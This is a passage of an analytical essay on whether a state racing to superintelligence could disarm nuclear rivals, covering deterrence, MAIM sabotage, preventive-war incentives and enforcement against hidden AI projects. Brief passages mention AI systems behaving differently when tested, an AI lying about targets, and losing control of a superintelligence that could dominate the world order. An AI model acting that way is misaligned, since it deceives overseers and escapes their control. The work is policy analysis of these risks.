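Pimpale's example requires the price of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold. The article forecasts a fall of about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the two sides level. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious, because research and administration make up only half to two thirds of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold, and any further reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and assembly. That may be possible, since testing and design account for most of the price of some parts. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Advances in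 robotics, which Pimpale leaves out, could cut costs further.

The first mover may not need each method to work perfectly. A strike that destroyed most of a rival's missiles might leave few enough for a mediocre missile defense to stop. American nuclear planners have long thought it worth limiting the damage from a war, since they see losing two cities as very different from losing 20. Many academic strategists reply that no sane leader would choose to lose even two. Combining a strike with missile defense is the most plausible route to a decisive advantage, but the first mover would have to be willing to risk its own cities, and its rivals would have to believe it was willing.

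Rendall and colleagues object to Fearon's whole approach. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon doubts the value of defining something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to imagine before modern medicine.

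Fearon anticipates this sort of argument and calls it "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If an AI could hack into nuclear control systems, for example, the defender could disconnect them, but someone could then suppose that the AI can brainwash the people who run them. Fearon admits he has no answer to that, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not then be among anyone's five biggest problems. If every power that physics allows counts as a realistic threat, the only rational policy is to destroy all such research everywhere at once. Racing to acquire those powers would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

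This doesn't prove that superintelligence couldn't disarm a nuclear state, and Rendall and colleagues are right that confident claims about its limits are unwarranted. But they also oppose racing, and the uncertainty is a poor reason to try to win. A first mover would need to be confident beforehand that a disarming strike would work, so the defender only has to keep the outcome in doubt.

A superintelligence might give a state the confidence to attack a rival's nuclear weapons. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported, with complete certainty, that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Nobody could test the claim, and perhaps nobody could follow the reasoning behind it. If the president ordered an attack and the system was mistaken or lying, American cities could be destroyed in retaliation. The first mover's military advantage therefore depends partly on how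 well it can control the system.

### The delay between invention and use

Even a brilliant weapon design is no use until someone builds the weapon. A state has to fit out factories, find suppliers and train soldiers, and Fearon expects this to involve thousands of small decisions, many of them disputed by people with different goals. AI could make some of those decisions faster, but it would still have to wait for materials, construction and tests.

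Even the atomic bomb didn't immediately give its owner dominance over other states. In Grace's discussion, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the United States had only a few bombs and that its bombers might not have got through. The Soviet Union had also recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might not have stopped it.

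The delay matters because the nearest follower is probably only about a year from having its own superintelligence. The Trump administration estimates that its Golden Dome missile defence system will take three years to build, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers optimistic. A first mover's superintelligence would presumably speed up the work, but to finish before the follower caught up, it would have to cut the time by more than two thirds.

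According to Winter-Levy, a first mover's power over other states depends on how fast AI turns into a military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes first, it opens a "window of vulnerability". Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and the US Navy became good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike. A very fast jump in AI could open a wider window. But bureaucracy would also slow the attacker, since generals have to test plans and rewrite doctrine before using a new weapon.

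Rivals would notice if the leader built millions of underwater sensors or thousands of interceptors, and they would start building countermeasures. They might not notice that it had become much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already had. Superior analysis and hacking need relatively little construction, so they are the most likely sources of surprise. But Fearon thinks that a cyberattack on nuclear command would probably disable it only temporarily. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored control.

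A follower that builds its own superintelligence during the delay will still have a working nuclear arsenal. It can use the system to design better decoys, protect its networks and find weaknesses in the first mover's forces. The first mover may still be ahead, and its lead may grow if AI research accelerates itself. But it will have failed to prevent proliferation, which was the reason for racing. Aschenbrenner describes a worse outcome if the race is close, in which both sides invent weapons so quickly that each new one upsets deterrence again.

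### Keeping control of the winning system

The first mover has this power only if it controls its superintelligence. If the system pursues other aims, the state has built a new rival, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the system might end up at the top of the international order.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the conditions that would justify racing also make losing control of the system more likely. To be decisive, the winning system has to outmatch every army and every other advanced AI, including those of states working together. That is most plausible if its abilities grow extremely fast. But methods that keep a weaker system under control may fail on a much stronger one, and very fast growth leaves little time to invent replacements. A slower transition would be easier to manage but would give rivals time to catch up.

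Racing shortens the time further. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to divert money and researchers from safety work, encourage secrecy and make it harder for Americans and Chinese to cooperate on safety research. Safety work is already difficult because advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so a system that passes its tests may act differently in use.

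A government might understand all this and still race to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, which would put human survival at stake. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers that outcome just as bad, whether China loses control of the system or uses it to dominate. On those figures the government will build, but its only reason to accept the 10% risk is the 20% risk from China.

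Aschenbrenner and others who favor racing reply that a large lead would leave time to pause for safety work. This is their best reply, and it would be a good one if the lead were long enough. But the leader would have to use the same months both to make its system safe and to build the forces to stop everyone else from building superintelligence.

| Lead over nearest follower | Left after a six-month safety pause | Share of a three-year weapons programme |
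|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | None |
| 12 months | 6 months | One sixth |
| 24 months | 18 months | Half |

The six-month pause in the table is Aschenbrenner's example, and nobody knows whether it would be long enough. The three years come from the Golden Dome estimate, so superintelligence might shorten them considerably. But the leader could save that time only by using the system heavily, which is risky if the safety work is unfinished. A longer lead would ease this conflict between safety work and building weapons, but it would also show rivals that they were losing and might provoke an attack.

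A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner assumed the leader would do this, and argue that the Trump administration has pursued dominance in AI while showing little concern for alignment.

### What different followers could resist

If the first mover keeps control, its power would vary widely from one state to another, and whether a state has nuclear weapons would matter most.

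States without nuclear weapons would be roughly as outmatched as Iraq was in 1991. Fearon accepts that advanced AI could help its first users defeat such states, though he guesses that it would favour defenders once both sides had it. A first mover could probably destroy a large data centre in a non-nuclear country without much risk to itself. Lasting control would be harder. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and lost both wars. Stopping large AI projects is easier than running a country, but as training gets cheaper the first mover would have to search for smaller and smaller sites. A threatened state could also look for a nuclear-armed protector or try to build its own bomb.

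The smaller nuclear powers are harder to coerce than states without nuclear weapons, though possibly not for long. They have fewer warheads and delivery systems than Russia or China, so a strike followed by missile defence is more likely to succeed against them. Some also depend heavily on larger neighbours, as North Korea does on China for coal and food. For these reasons *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* judges them much easier to overpower than the two larger powers. One surviving bomb could still destroy a city, and the first mover would have to decide whether stopping an AI project was worth that risk.

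Russia has a large and varied arsenal but little AI industry. The essay predicts that its nuclear weapons will hold off an attack while its economy falls further behind, until the state becomes politically weak, as the Soviet Union did. This is speculative, and the decline might be too slow to prevent proliferation. If the cost of training falls even threefold a year, Russia could probably afford its own superintelligence within a few years of the first.

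China has both a nuclear arsenal and a strong AI industry. According to the essay, the United States probably couldn't disarm China even if it built superintelligence first. China's own AI would help it build new second-strike forces quickly enough to keep an attacker unsure that a first strike would succeed, and any delay would give it time to build more. If China won instead, the United States would be in a similar position, and its larger arsenal would protect it further.

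The first mover would have the most power over the states furthest from building superintelligence and the least over its nearest follower. It might use force, or the threat of it, to stop many non-nuclear states from building one. But if its nearest nuclear-armed rival built a superintelligence and refused to cooperate, that rival could give a copy to any state the first mover was trying to stop.

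## How rivals respond to a state about to win

A nuclear-armed rival could also act before the race ended. "Race then prevent" requires the rival to let the leader build superintelligence, but the theory of war gives a reason it might attack instead.

### Why a leader struggles to promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle they could always reach a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. In a 1995 article on rational explanations for war, James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One explanation is that governments hide their strength or intentions and so misjudge each other. Another is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know everything relevant, because no court or police force can make a state keep its word once it is stronger.

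*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) considers a state that is strong now but declining, and that could use force to lock in a good outcome. To prevent that, its rising rival has to promise it at least as much, and usually has to deliver part of this later. But the rival will be able to get better terms by then, and if power shifts far and fast enough, it is certain to want to break its promise. The declining state foresees this and fights while it is still strong.

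Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, turns this into a condition for war, which is easiest to see with only two periods. Let *x* be the benefits the two states can divide today, and *V* the value of everything they will divide later. The declining state would win a war with probability *p*₁ today and *p*₂ later. War today destroys *x*, any war leaves only a share *s* of the later benefits, and the winner takes what is left. Fighting now is therefore worth *p*₁*sV* to the declining state. If it waits, the most it can count on is all of today's benefits plus what it could still win by fighting later, which is *x* + *p*₂*sV*. It fights now if

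*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *x* / (*sV*)

The left side is the power it expects to lose. The right side is small when the rising state can hand over little today compared with what is at stake later.

Suppose today's benefits are worth 1 and later ones 10, and the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 10%. A conventional war that left 90% of the later benefits would be worth 4.5 to the declining state, and waiting would be worth 1.9, so it fights. Both sides would prefer an equal split of everything, which would give each 5.5, but they can't secure one because the rising state would have no reason to keep to it later.

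A more destructive war makes fighting less attractive:

| Share of later benefits that survives a war | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 1.9 | Fight |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | Fight |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.25 | Either |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.1 | Wait |

If the states were certain that any war would be nuclear, the declining one would wait. But it can choose a limited attack that might not escalate. Suppose a limited attack is worth 4.5 if it doesn't escalate, waiting is worth 1.9, and nuclear war counts as a loss of 20. The attack is worthwhile if the chance of escalation is below about 11%. If nuclear war counts as a loss of 100, the limit is about 2.5%. Nuclear weapons therefore make a preventive attack much less likely, but they don't rule it out for a government that is confident of keeping the war small.

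Powell admits that the condition seems to require a very large shift in power, and that states can often offset part of a shift by spending more on arms. A state that is behind in a slow AI transition could do that. It would have less chance to adjust to an abrupt jump, and the case for racing also assumes an abrupt jump.

According to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018), the models of Fearon and Powell imply that a rising state won't start a war, because it will be stronger later. Monteiro and Debs object that Germany and Japan were rising when they went to war in the Second World War. If the models are right, rivals can learn very little from the leading state's peaceful behaviour during an AI race, because a state that planned to dominate them would also behave peacefully until it had won.

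In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways around this by asking how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to end their existence as independent states, which they call "trampling". One obstacle, which they call the power shift problem, is that penalties that matter today may not matter to a state with overwhelming power. A large sum held as a guarantee could become trivial if AI made the economy grow very fast. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other governments can usually punish a cheat only because it will need something from them later. Another obstacle, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. A sincere president may lose the next election, or may become more aggressive once domination looks easy.

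They are more hopeful about what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted it. The United States might, for example, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI has to follow. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the AI would also have to block attempts to build a replacement without that rule. China would then need a way to check that the AI had the rule and would obey it, and nobody yet knows how to provide one.

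Rivals may not need complete reassurance. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use it to trample its rivals. If the Chinese government gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put its chance of being trampled at one in eight. A promise that halved the last probability would halve the danger, which might be enough to prevent an attack. If a rival expected to catch up eventually, the promise would only need to last until then.

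Leaving the work to private companies would not reassure rivals much. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In Superintelligence Strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack.

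The threat would mostly be between the United States and China. Delaney notes that Russia may have even more reason to act, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Rivals would have a motive whether or not they expected the leader to control its system, because a leader that kept control could dominate them and one that lost it might get everyone killed.

Rivals' options range from hacking that quietly spoils a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Delaney lists them in order of severity, beginning with cyberattacks. Next is deniable sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's grid connection, then the assassination of leading researchers, then conventional missiles. The most severe options are small nuclear weapons used on AI sites and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics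 across a continent.

The trigger is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research and development. At that point a lead of a few months might become unbeatable, and people would have little oversight of what the AI was building.

MAIM is partly a prediction that states will behave like this anyway and partly a recommendation for making that behaviour safer. Under the recommendation, states would agree on a ladder of increasingly serious responses, discuss red lines, open projects to inspection and avoid fortifying data centres in ways that a rival could see as a bid for dominance. Aschenbrenner's plan requires nearly the opposite, because a state that wants to win has to lock down its labs. Leaving labs exposed also creates a risk that is easy to miss in the recommendation. Foreign spies who can enter a lab to watch or disrupt it can also steal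 the weights, so MAIM could undermine the nonproliferation that Hendrycks and colleagues want as another part of their strategy.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a personal probability, for the case in which the United States leads:

| Claim | Probability, if the claims above it hold |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
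| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
| The United States backs down | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but a strategy with a risk anywhere near that of a confrontation between nuclear powers needs a very large benefit to justify it.

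### Whether sabotage would work

A state that wants to intervene at the last safe moment has to know when that moment is. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, worry about premature attacks based on bad information. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, worries about sudden advances that catch rivals off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems arise in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right, but their defense of MAIM concedes how dangerous racing is.

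Delaney thinks China could follow technical progress in American labs fairly well, since their security is unlikely to keep Chinese spies out. Judging where that progress will lead is much harder. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may have accurate reports from inside the labs and still not realise that it is about to lose.

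Even with good information, a government would need to decide what counts as going too far. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the standard view that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to respond when someone crosses it. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that mutual assured destruction had such a red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. But an AI project can grow in small steps, each too minor to fight over.

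Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise lines. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which flies more cautiously near NATO countries than it would if incursions were sure to go unpunished. But a government knowingly orders an attack on a power grid as a single act, whereas private companies automate research a little at a time. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this automation may already have begun, given how much AI engineering coding agents now do. No government has publicly treated this as a reason for sabotage.

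Abecassis also objects that a recursion could be over within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years, and that governments could set an earlier red line if they had inspectors in place. The second reply is stronger, because nobody has observed a recursion and the projections are untested. But it makes MAIM depend on an agreement that states haven't yet made.

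The critics disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how easy the targets would be to destroy. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think an attacker wouldn't need to hit that many, because the leading projects rely on a few enormous data centres that give off too much heat to bury easily, and on a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. A leader could spread its training over many sites or move it underground, but that would be expensive and would slow it down.

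Each side may be right about a different stage of the race. Destroying one huge data centre could end a state's lead if its nearest rival were only months behind. It wouldn't stop a state that had already copied its system to many clusters or found a way to use far fewer chips. Sabotage would therefore work best early, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat would deter anyone even if the attacks were effective. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what sabotage would have destroyed, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat still slows the leading state, which has to spend resources on protection, and that a leader that ignores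 repeated warnings reveals its intentions. The objection is also weaker if an attacker can threaten more than the AI project, but that means threatening a wider war.

Mazarr worries most that constant readiness to attack could itself cause a war. Each side would study the other's labs with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and one misread report could start the fighting. MAD was comparatively stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would require both sides to be ready to strike first at all times. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM with the use of force against Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to last only some years, until states can set up something more stable, and they expect the ladder of responses to give both sides warnings and time to negotiate.

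The ladder is an improvement on a sudden missile attack. A spoiled training run kills nobody, and the leader may not be sure who was responsible. But covert sabotage is a poor warning if the victim mistakes it for a technical fault. It could also convince the leader to hurry or to sabotage its rival in return. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China. States that expect to deal with each other again usually have more reason to hold back. But a race for a decisive advantage could be more like a game played once, because the winner may never need the loser's cooperation again.

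Mazarr instead proposes resilience, which Frelinger and Mueller also recommend, and a promise by both governments not to attack each other's AI projects. This makes sense if superintelligence arrives in many small, uneven steps, as Mazarr expects. It would do little for a state that believed it was about to lose everything, because a promise not to attack has the same commitment problem as a promise not to dominate.

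### When the odds of attack are highest

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, give a framework for judging how likely such an attack is. It has four variables, listed here as Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, reports them:

- **The expected shift in power.** A state has more reason to attack if it expects the shift to be large, fast and lasting.
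- **How well preventive measures would work.** An attack that gains only a few weeks is rarely worth a war.
- **What those measures would cost.** Against a nuclear power, the cost includes the risk of nuclear retaliation.
- **How inevitable conflict seems.** A government is more likely to attack now if it expects the rival to fight it or make intolerable demands later.

They find that an attack is more likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely when those leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. Aschenbrenner holds all of these beliefs about superintelligence, and an American government that adopted the case for racing would have to hold most of them too. If that government argued for its project in public, it would give Chinese leaders the beliefs most likely to make them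 attack.

After considering three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash still judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They reach the same conclusion in their revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The four variables help explain why. Even a frightened government may think an attack wouldn't stop its rival for long, or would be too dangerous if the rival had nuclear weapons.

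They also find that a preventive attack is relatively more likely to be aimed at preserving a monopoly on AGI than at preventing one. Before anyone has AGI, a follower has to risk war over a danger it can't yet see. Afterwards, the first mover knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons. Under "race then prevent", the first mover is therefore more likely to start a war than the rival it overtakes. Even if China probably won't attack, any estimate of the risk of racing has to include the war that the winner might start.

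Another RAND paper, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence"), draws on earlier power shifts and on nuclear proliferation. It argues that leaders may find a danger nobody can measure too great to tolerate, but that they may also hesitate to take enormous risks when they can't tell how large the danger is or how soon it will arrive. Like Burdette and Demelash, it treats the periods both before and after the first AGI as dangerous.

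Even if the odds of an attack are low, they could rise quickly. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself. They also see a danger in Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A crisis there would give the United States and China other reasons to fight, and a strike on AI sites would seem much less extraordinary during a war.

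### Why winning the race may defeat its purpose

Katzke and Futerman use these incentives to argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, because the beliefs that justify racing also give a rival a reason to attack. They think a rival that doesn't want a nuclear war might still judge that it could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a few small nuclear weapons against AI sites without provoking full retaliation. It would have to act before the leader finished, because it couldn't deter anything once the leader had a decisive advantage.

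They allow three ways in which a state could race without this danger. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing either, and the state would have much less reason to hurry. Second, the project might stay secret, but it would need enormous amounts of electricity and computing, which are hard to hide. In a shorter essay, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) add that spies would notice where well-known researchers had gone, and that even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked. Third, rivals might think they could still win. That would make an attack less likely only while the race stayed close, and in a close race the leader has no time for safety and can't be sure of winning.

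The third exception probably describes late 2026 best. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney expects China to believe it can catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing the leader's weights. A government that thinks this way has little reason to bomb a rival. This view also weakens the case for racing, because a state that can catch up within months won't be at the leader's mercy for long.

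The argument does have a gap, because a government can be worried enough to race but not worried enough to attack. Racing costs money, while attacking a nuclear power risks national destruction. Suppose that losing to a rival with a decisive advantage would do a government 100 units of harm, and that racing does 5 units of harm but halves the chance of losing. Racing is then worthwhile if the government thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the advantage is real. Now suppose that an attack would certainly stop the rival but carries a 5% chance of a nuclear war that would do 1,000 units of harm. The attack would do 50 units of harm on average, so a government that could no longer catch up would attack only if it thought there was more than a 50% chance that the advantage was real. Between 10% and 50%, a government would race but not attack.

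A state trying to win would find it hard to keep its rivals in that range until the end, because its own success would push them out. As its AI improved and its lead grew, rivals would get better evidence that the advantage was real and have less hope of catching up. If the leader tried to hide its progress, rivals would have to guess at it, and some might guess too high. The danger of attack is therefore greatest just before the leader wins, provided the decisive advantage exists. Without that advantage, the leader wouldn't have the power to stop everyone else even after winning.

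Public alarm creates a difficulty for both strategies. Import AI asks whether people who expect very powerful AI should tell policymakers so, since leaders who believe them may be more willing to attack. Agreement first also needs leaders to take superintelligence seriously, so it can't avoid this risk by keeping them uninformed, but it does give them another way to respond. A government that fears its rival's superintelligence can offer to give up its own if the rival does the same, and Delaney notes that a China worried enough to attack would probably be willing to accept limits on itself. A state determined to win can't accept that offer, and can only promise its rivals that it will behave a certain way once they can no longer stop it.

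## How a first mover would stop others by force

Suppose that no rival attacks in time, and one state builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it. Under "race then prevent", it then has to stop every follower. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this strategy reckless but describes the hope behind it, which is that a decisive advantage would let the United States "quash any competing AI projects". The agenda leaves the method as a list of open questions. Research on finding hidden projects also tends not to cover how to stop them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips, but its analysis ends when inspectors find a violation.

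To stop a follower's project, the first mover has to detect it, judge that it is dangerous, reach it and disable it. Failure at any step lets the project continue, so the chance of stopping it is the product of the chances at each step. With a 99% chance of success at each of the four steps, the first mover would stop about 96% of projects. If a follower rebuilds, the first mover has to complete all four steps again.

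### Detecting a project

Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, these sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment, which is far larger than a building of that size normally needs. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one researcher's test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

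A builder could also divide the training among many small sites that periodically exchange their results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists this method's growing success among the difficulties inspectors face. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, finds that electricity records could expose many such sites in the United States. The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 H100s and uses about as much electricity as 20 homes, day and night. It would stand out if it had its own meter, because most businesses use much less electricity at night. If it shared a meter with a large factory, someone would have to inspect the site in person. In many scenarios, that would take around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the American workplace safety agency carries out.

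A government may be able to find hidden data centers on its own territory, but a first mover would be searching countries that want to hide their projects. It would need the help of power companies to get their records, and access to the airspace to fly surveillance aircraft. Satellites need neither, but they miss small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would escape detection if its builder worked hard to conceal it. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a state might generate that much covertly, since some aircraft carriers have reactors on that scale.

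A superintelligence could search satellite images, intercepted messages and financial records much faster than human analysts. It might also hack power companies that refused to share their data. These methods should help most against projects that leave records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search would leave about a million unaccounted for.

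But analysis can't find a site that gives off no signal, and the nearest follower would have good AI of its own to help it hide. A follower that stole a finished superintelligence might need only a small cluster to run it, so there would be no large training site to find.

The first mover would also be short of time. A training run that takes too long falls behind one that starts later with better chips and methods. Parshall puts the longest run worth starting at

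*T* = 1 / (*h* + *m* + *s*)

where *h*, *m* and *s* are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, the efficiency of training methods and spending. Under a treaty that restricted chips and research, these might add up to 0.49, which gives about two years. At today's pace, hardware and methods alone would bring the limit below nine months. Faster progress therefore gives the first mover less time to find a project. The builder, however, has to run more chips at once, which makes the project easier to see.

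### Judging whether it is dangerous

The first mover could find a data centre without knowing what it is for. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so alike, and so mixed together, that outsiders can't tell them apart without seeing commercial and military secrets. A superintelligence might be able to steal and interpret those secrets. The first mover would still have to decide what counts as too dangerous, which even people who favour strict limits disagree about. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strict limit on a training run ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. The right limit would also fall as methods improved.

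Even a very accurate detection system would raise many false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres large enough for about 100 H100s. Suppose that four out of 10,000 data centres hide a dangerous project, and that the first mover's superintelligence judges each site correctly 99% of the time. It would probably flag all four, along with about 100 innocent sites. Inspectors could visit all of these sites, but a state that bombed them instead would mostly hit innocent ones.

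Traditional intelligence could narrow the list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using informants and intercepted communications to look for covert research, as governments have done with secret weapons programmes. Such evidence can mislead, though. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons it didn't have.

The first mover could ban every cluster above a certain size rather than judge intentions. This would be simpler to enforce, but it would take computing away from hospitals, banks and universities and turn more governments against the first mover.

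### Reaching and disabling it

If a rival project belongs to a nuclear-armed state, the first mover may not dare to attack it. Against other states, superintelligence could help a lot. James Fearon accepts that a state far better at hacking than its enemy might disable the enemy's military communications, making its own conventional attacks much more effective for a while. But if both sides can get into each other's systems, he expects each to be less sure that its own weapons will work, which is a reason not to start a complicated operation.

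Iranian strikes in the Gulf provide some evidence of how data centres withstand attack. On 1 March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. Amazon divides each of its regions into zones so that one can fail without stopping the others. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, and disrupted banking and other services.

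A country without superintelligence could therefore use drones to disable large commercial data centres. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy, but interrupting a project is easier than ending it. A government that expected an attack would keep copies of its work, including any finished superintelligence, elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how to start again. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme.

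### From chip denial to occupation

The first mover could choose from a range of means. The ratings below are rough and assume the target has no nuclear weapons. Using the means in the last two rows against a nuclear-armed state could lead to nuclear war.

| Means | What it can achieve | Main cost to the first mover | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip denial | Keep new chips from followers | Lost trade, and dependence on the countries that make chips | Low |
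| Sanctions | Make a project costly for the government behind it | Lost trade and resentment | Low to moderate |
| Cyber sabotage | Delay a project, sometimes secretly | The target learns which weaknesses to repair | Moderate |
| Strikes on data centres | Destroy buildings and chips | Civilian harm and retaliation | High |
| Occupation | Search anywhere and prevent rebuilding | Soldiers and money for decades | Very high |

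Chip denial is the most attractive option because the first mover doesn't need to find any particular project. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new advanced chip, because so few companies make them, and could halt production if tracking failed. But chips that followers already own would keep working. A Chinese first mover would also have much less influence over the chipmakers than an American one.

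Sabotage and air strikes delay a rival's work, but neither prevents rebuilding. Occupation could prevent it, because soldiers and inspectors would stay, but it would be the hardest of the three for a first mover to carry out in many countries at once. Superintelligence might make a substitute possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable, and gives AI-enabled surveillance as an example. Such surveillance might seem much like an occupation to the people living under it.

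### The arithmetic of repetition

Prevention has to work every time. Suppose that followers make four hidden attempts a year for ten years, and the first mover stops each with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, it stops all 40 with probability *p*⁴⁰.

| Chance of stopping each attempt | Chance of stopping all 40 | Chance of stopping all 10, at one a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 60% |
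| 99% | 67% | 90% |
| 99.74% | 90% | 97% |

To have a 90% chance of lasting the decade, the first mover needs about a 99.7% chance of stopping each attempt. If it were equally likely to succeed at detecting, judging, reaching and disabling an attempt, it would need about a 99.93% chance of success at each step.

Ordinary policing falls far short of that. Parshall describes how the power company in British Columbia searched for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, at about 4,000 sites at the peak, and cut the theft by more than 80%. That was a success for the company, but a similar result would be a disaster for a first mover. Parshall's own inspection estimates are based on a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a covert network. A first mover with those odds against each of 40 separate networks would probably miss at least one network entirely.

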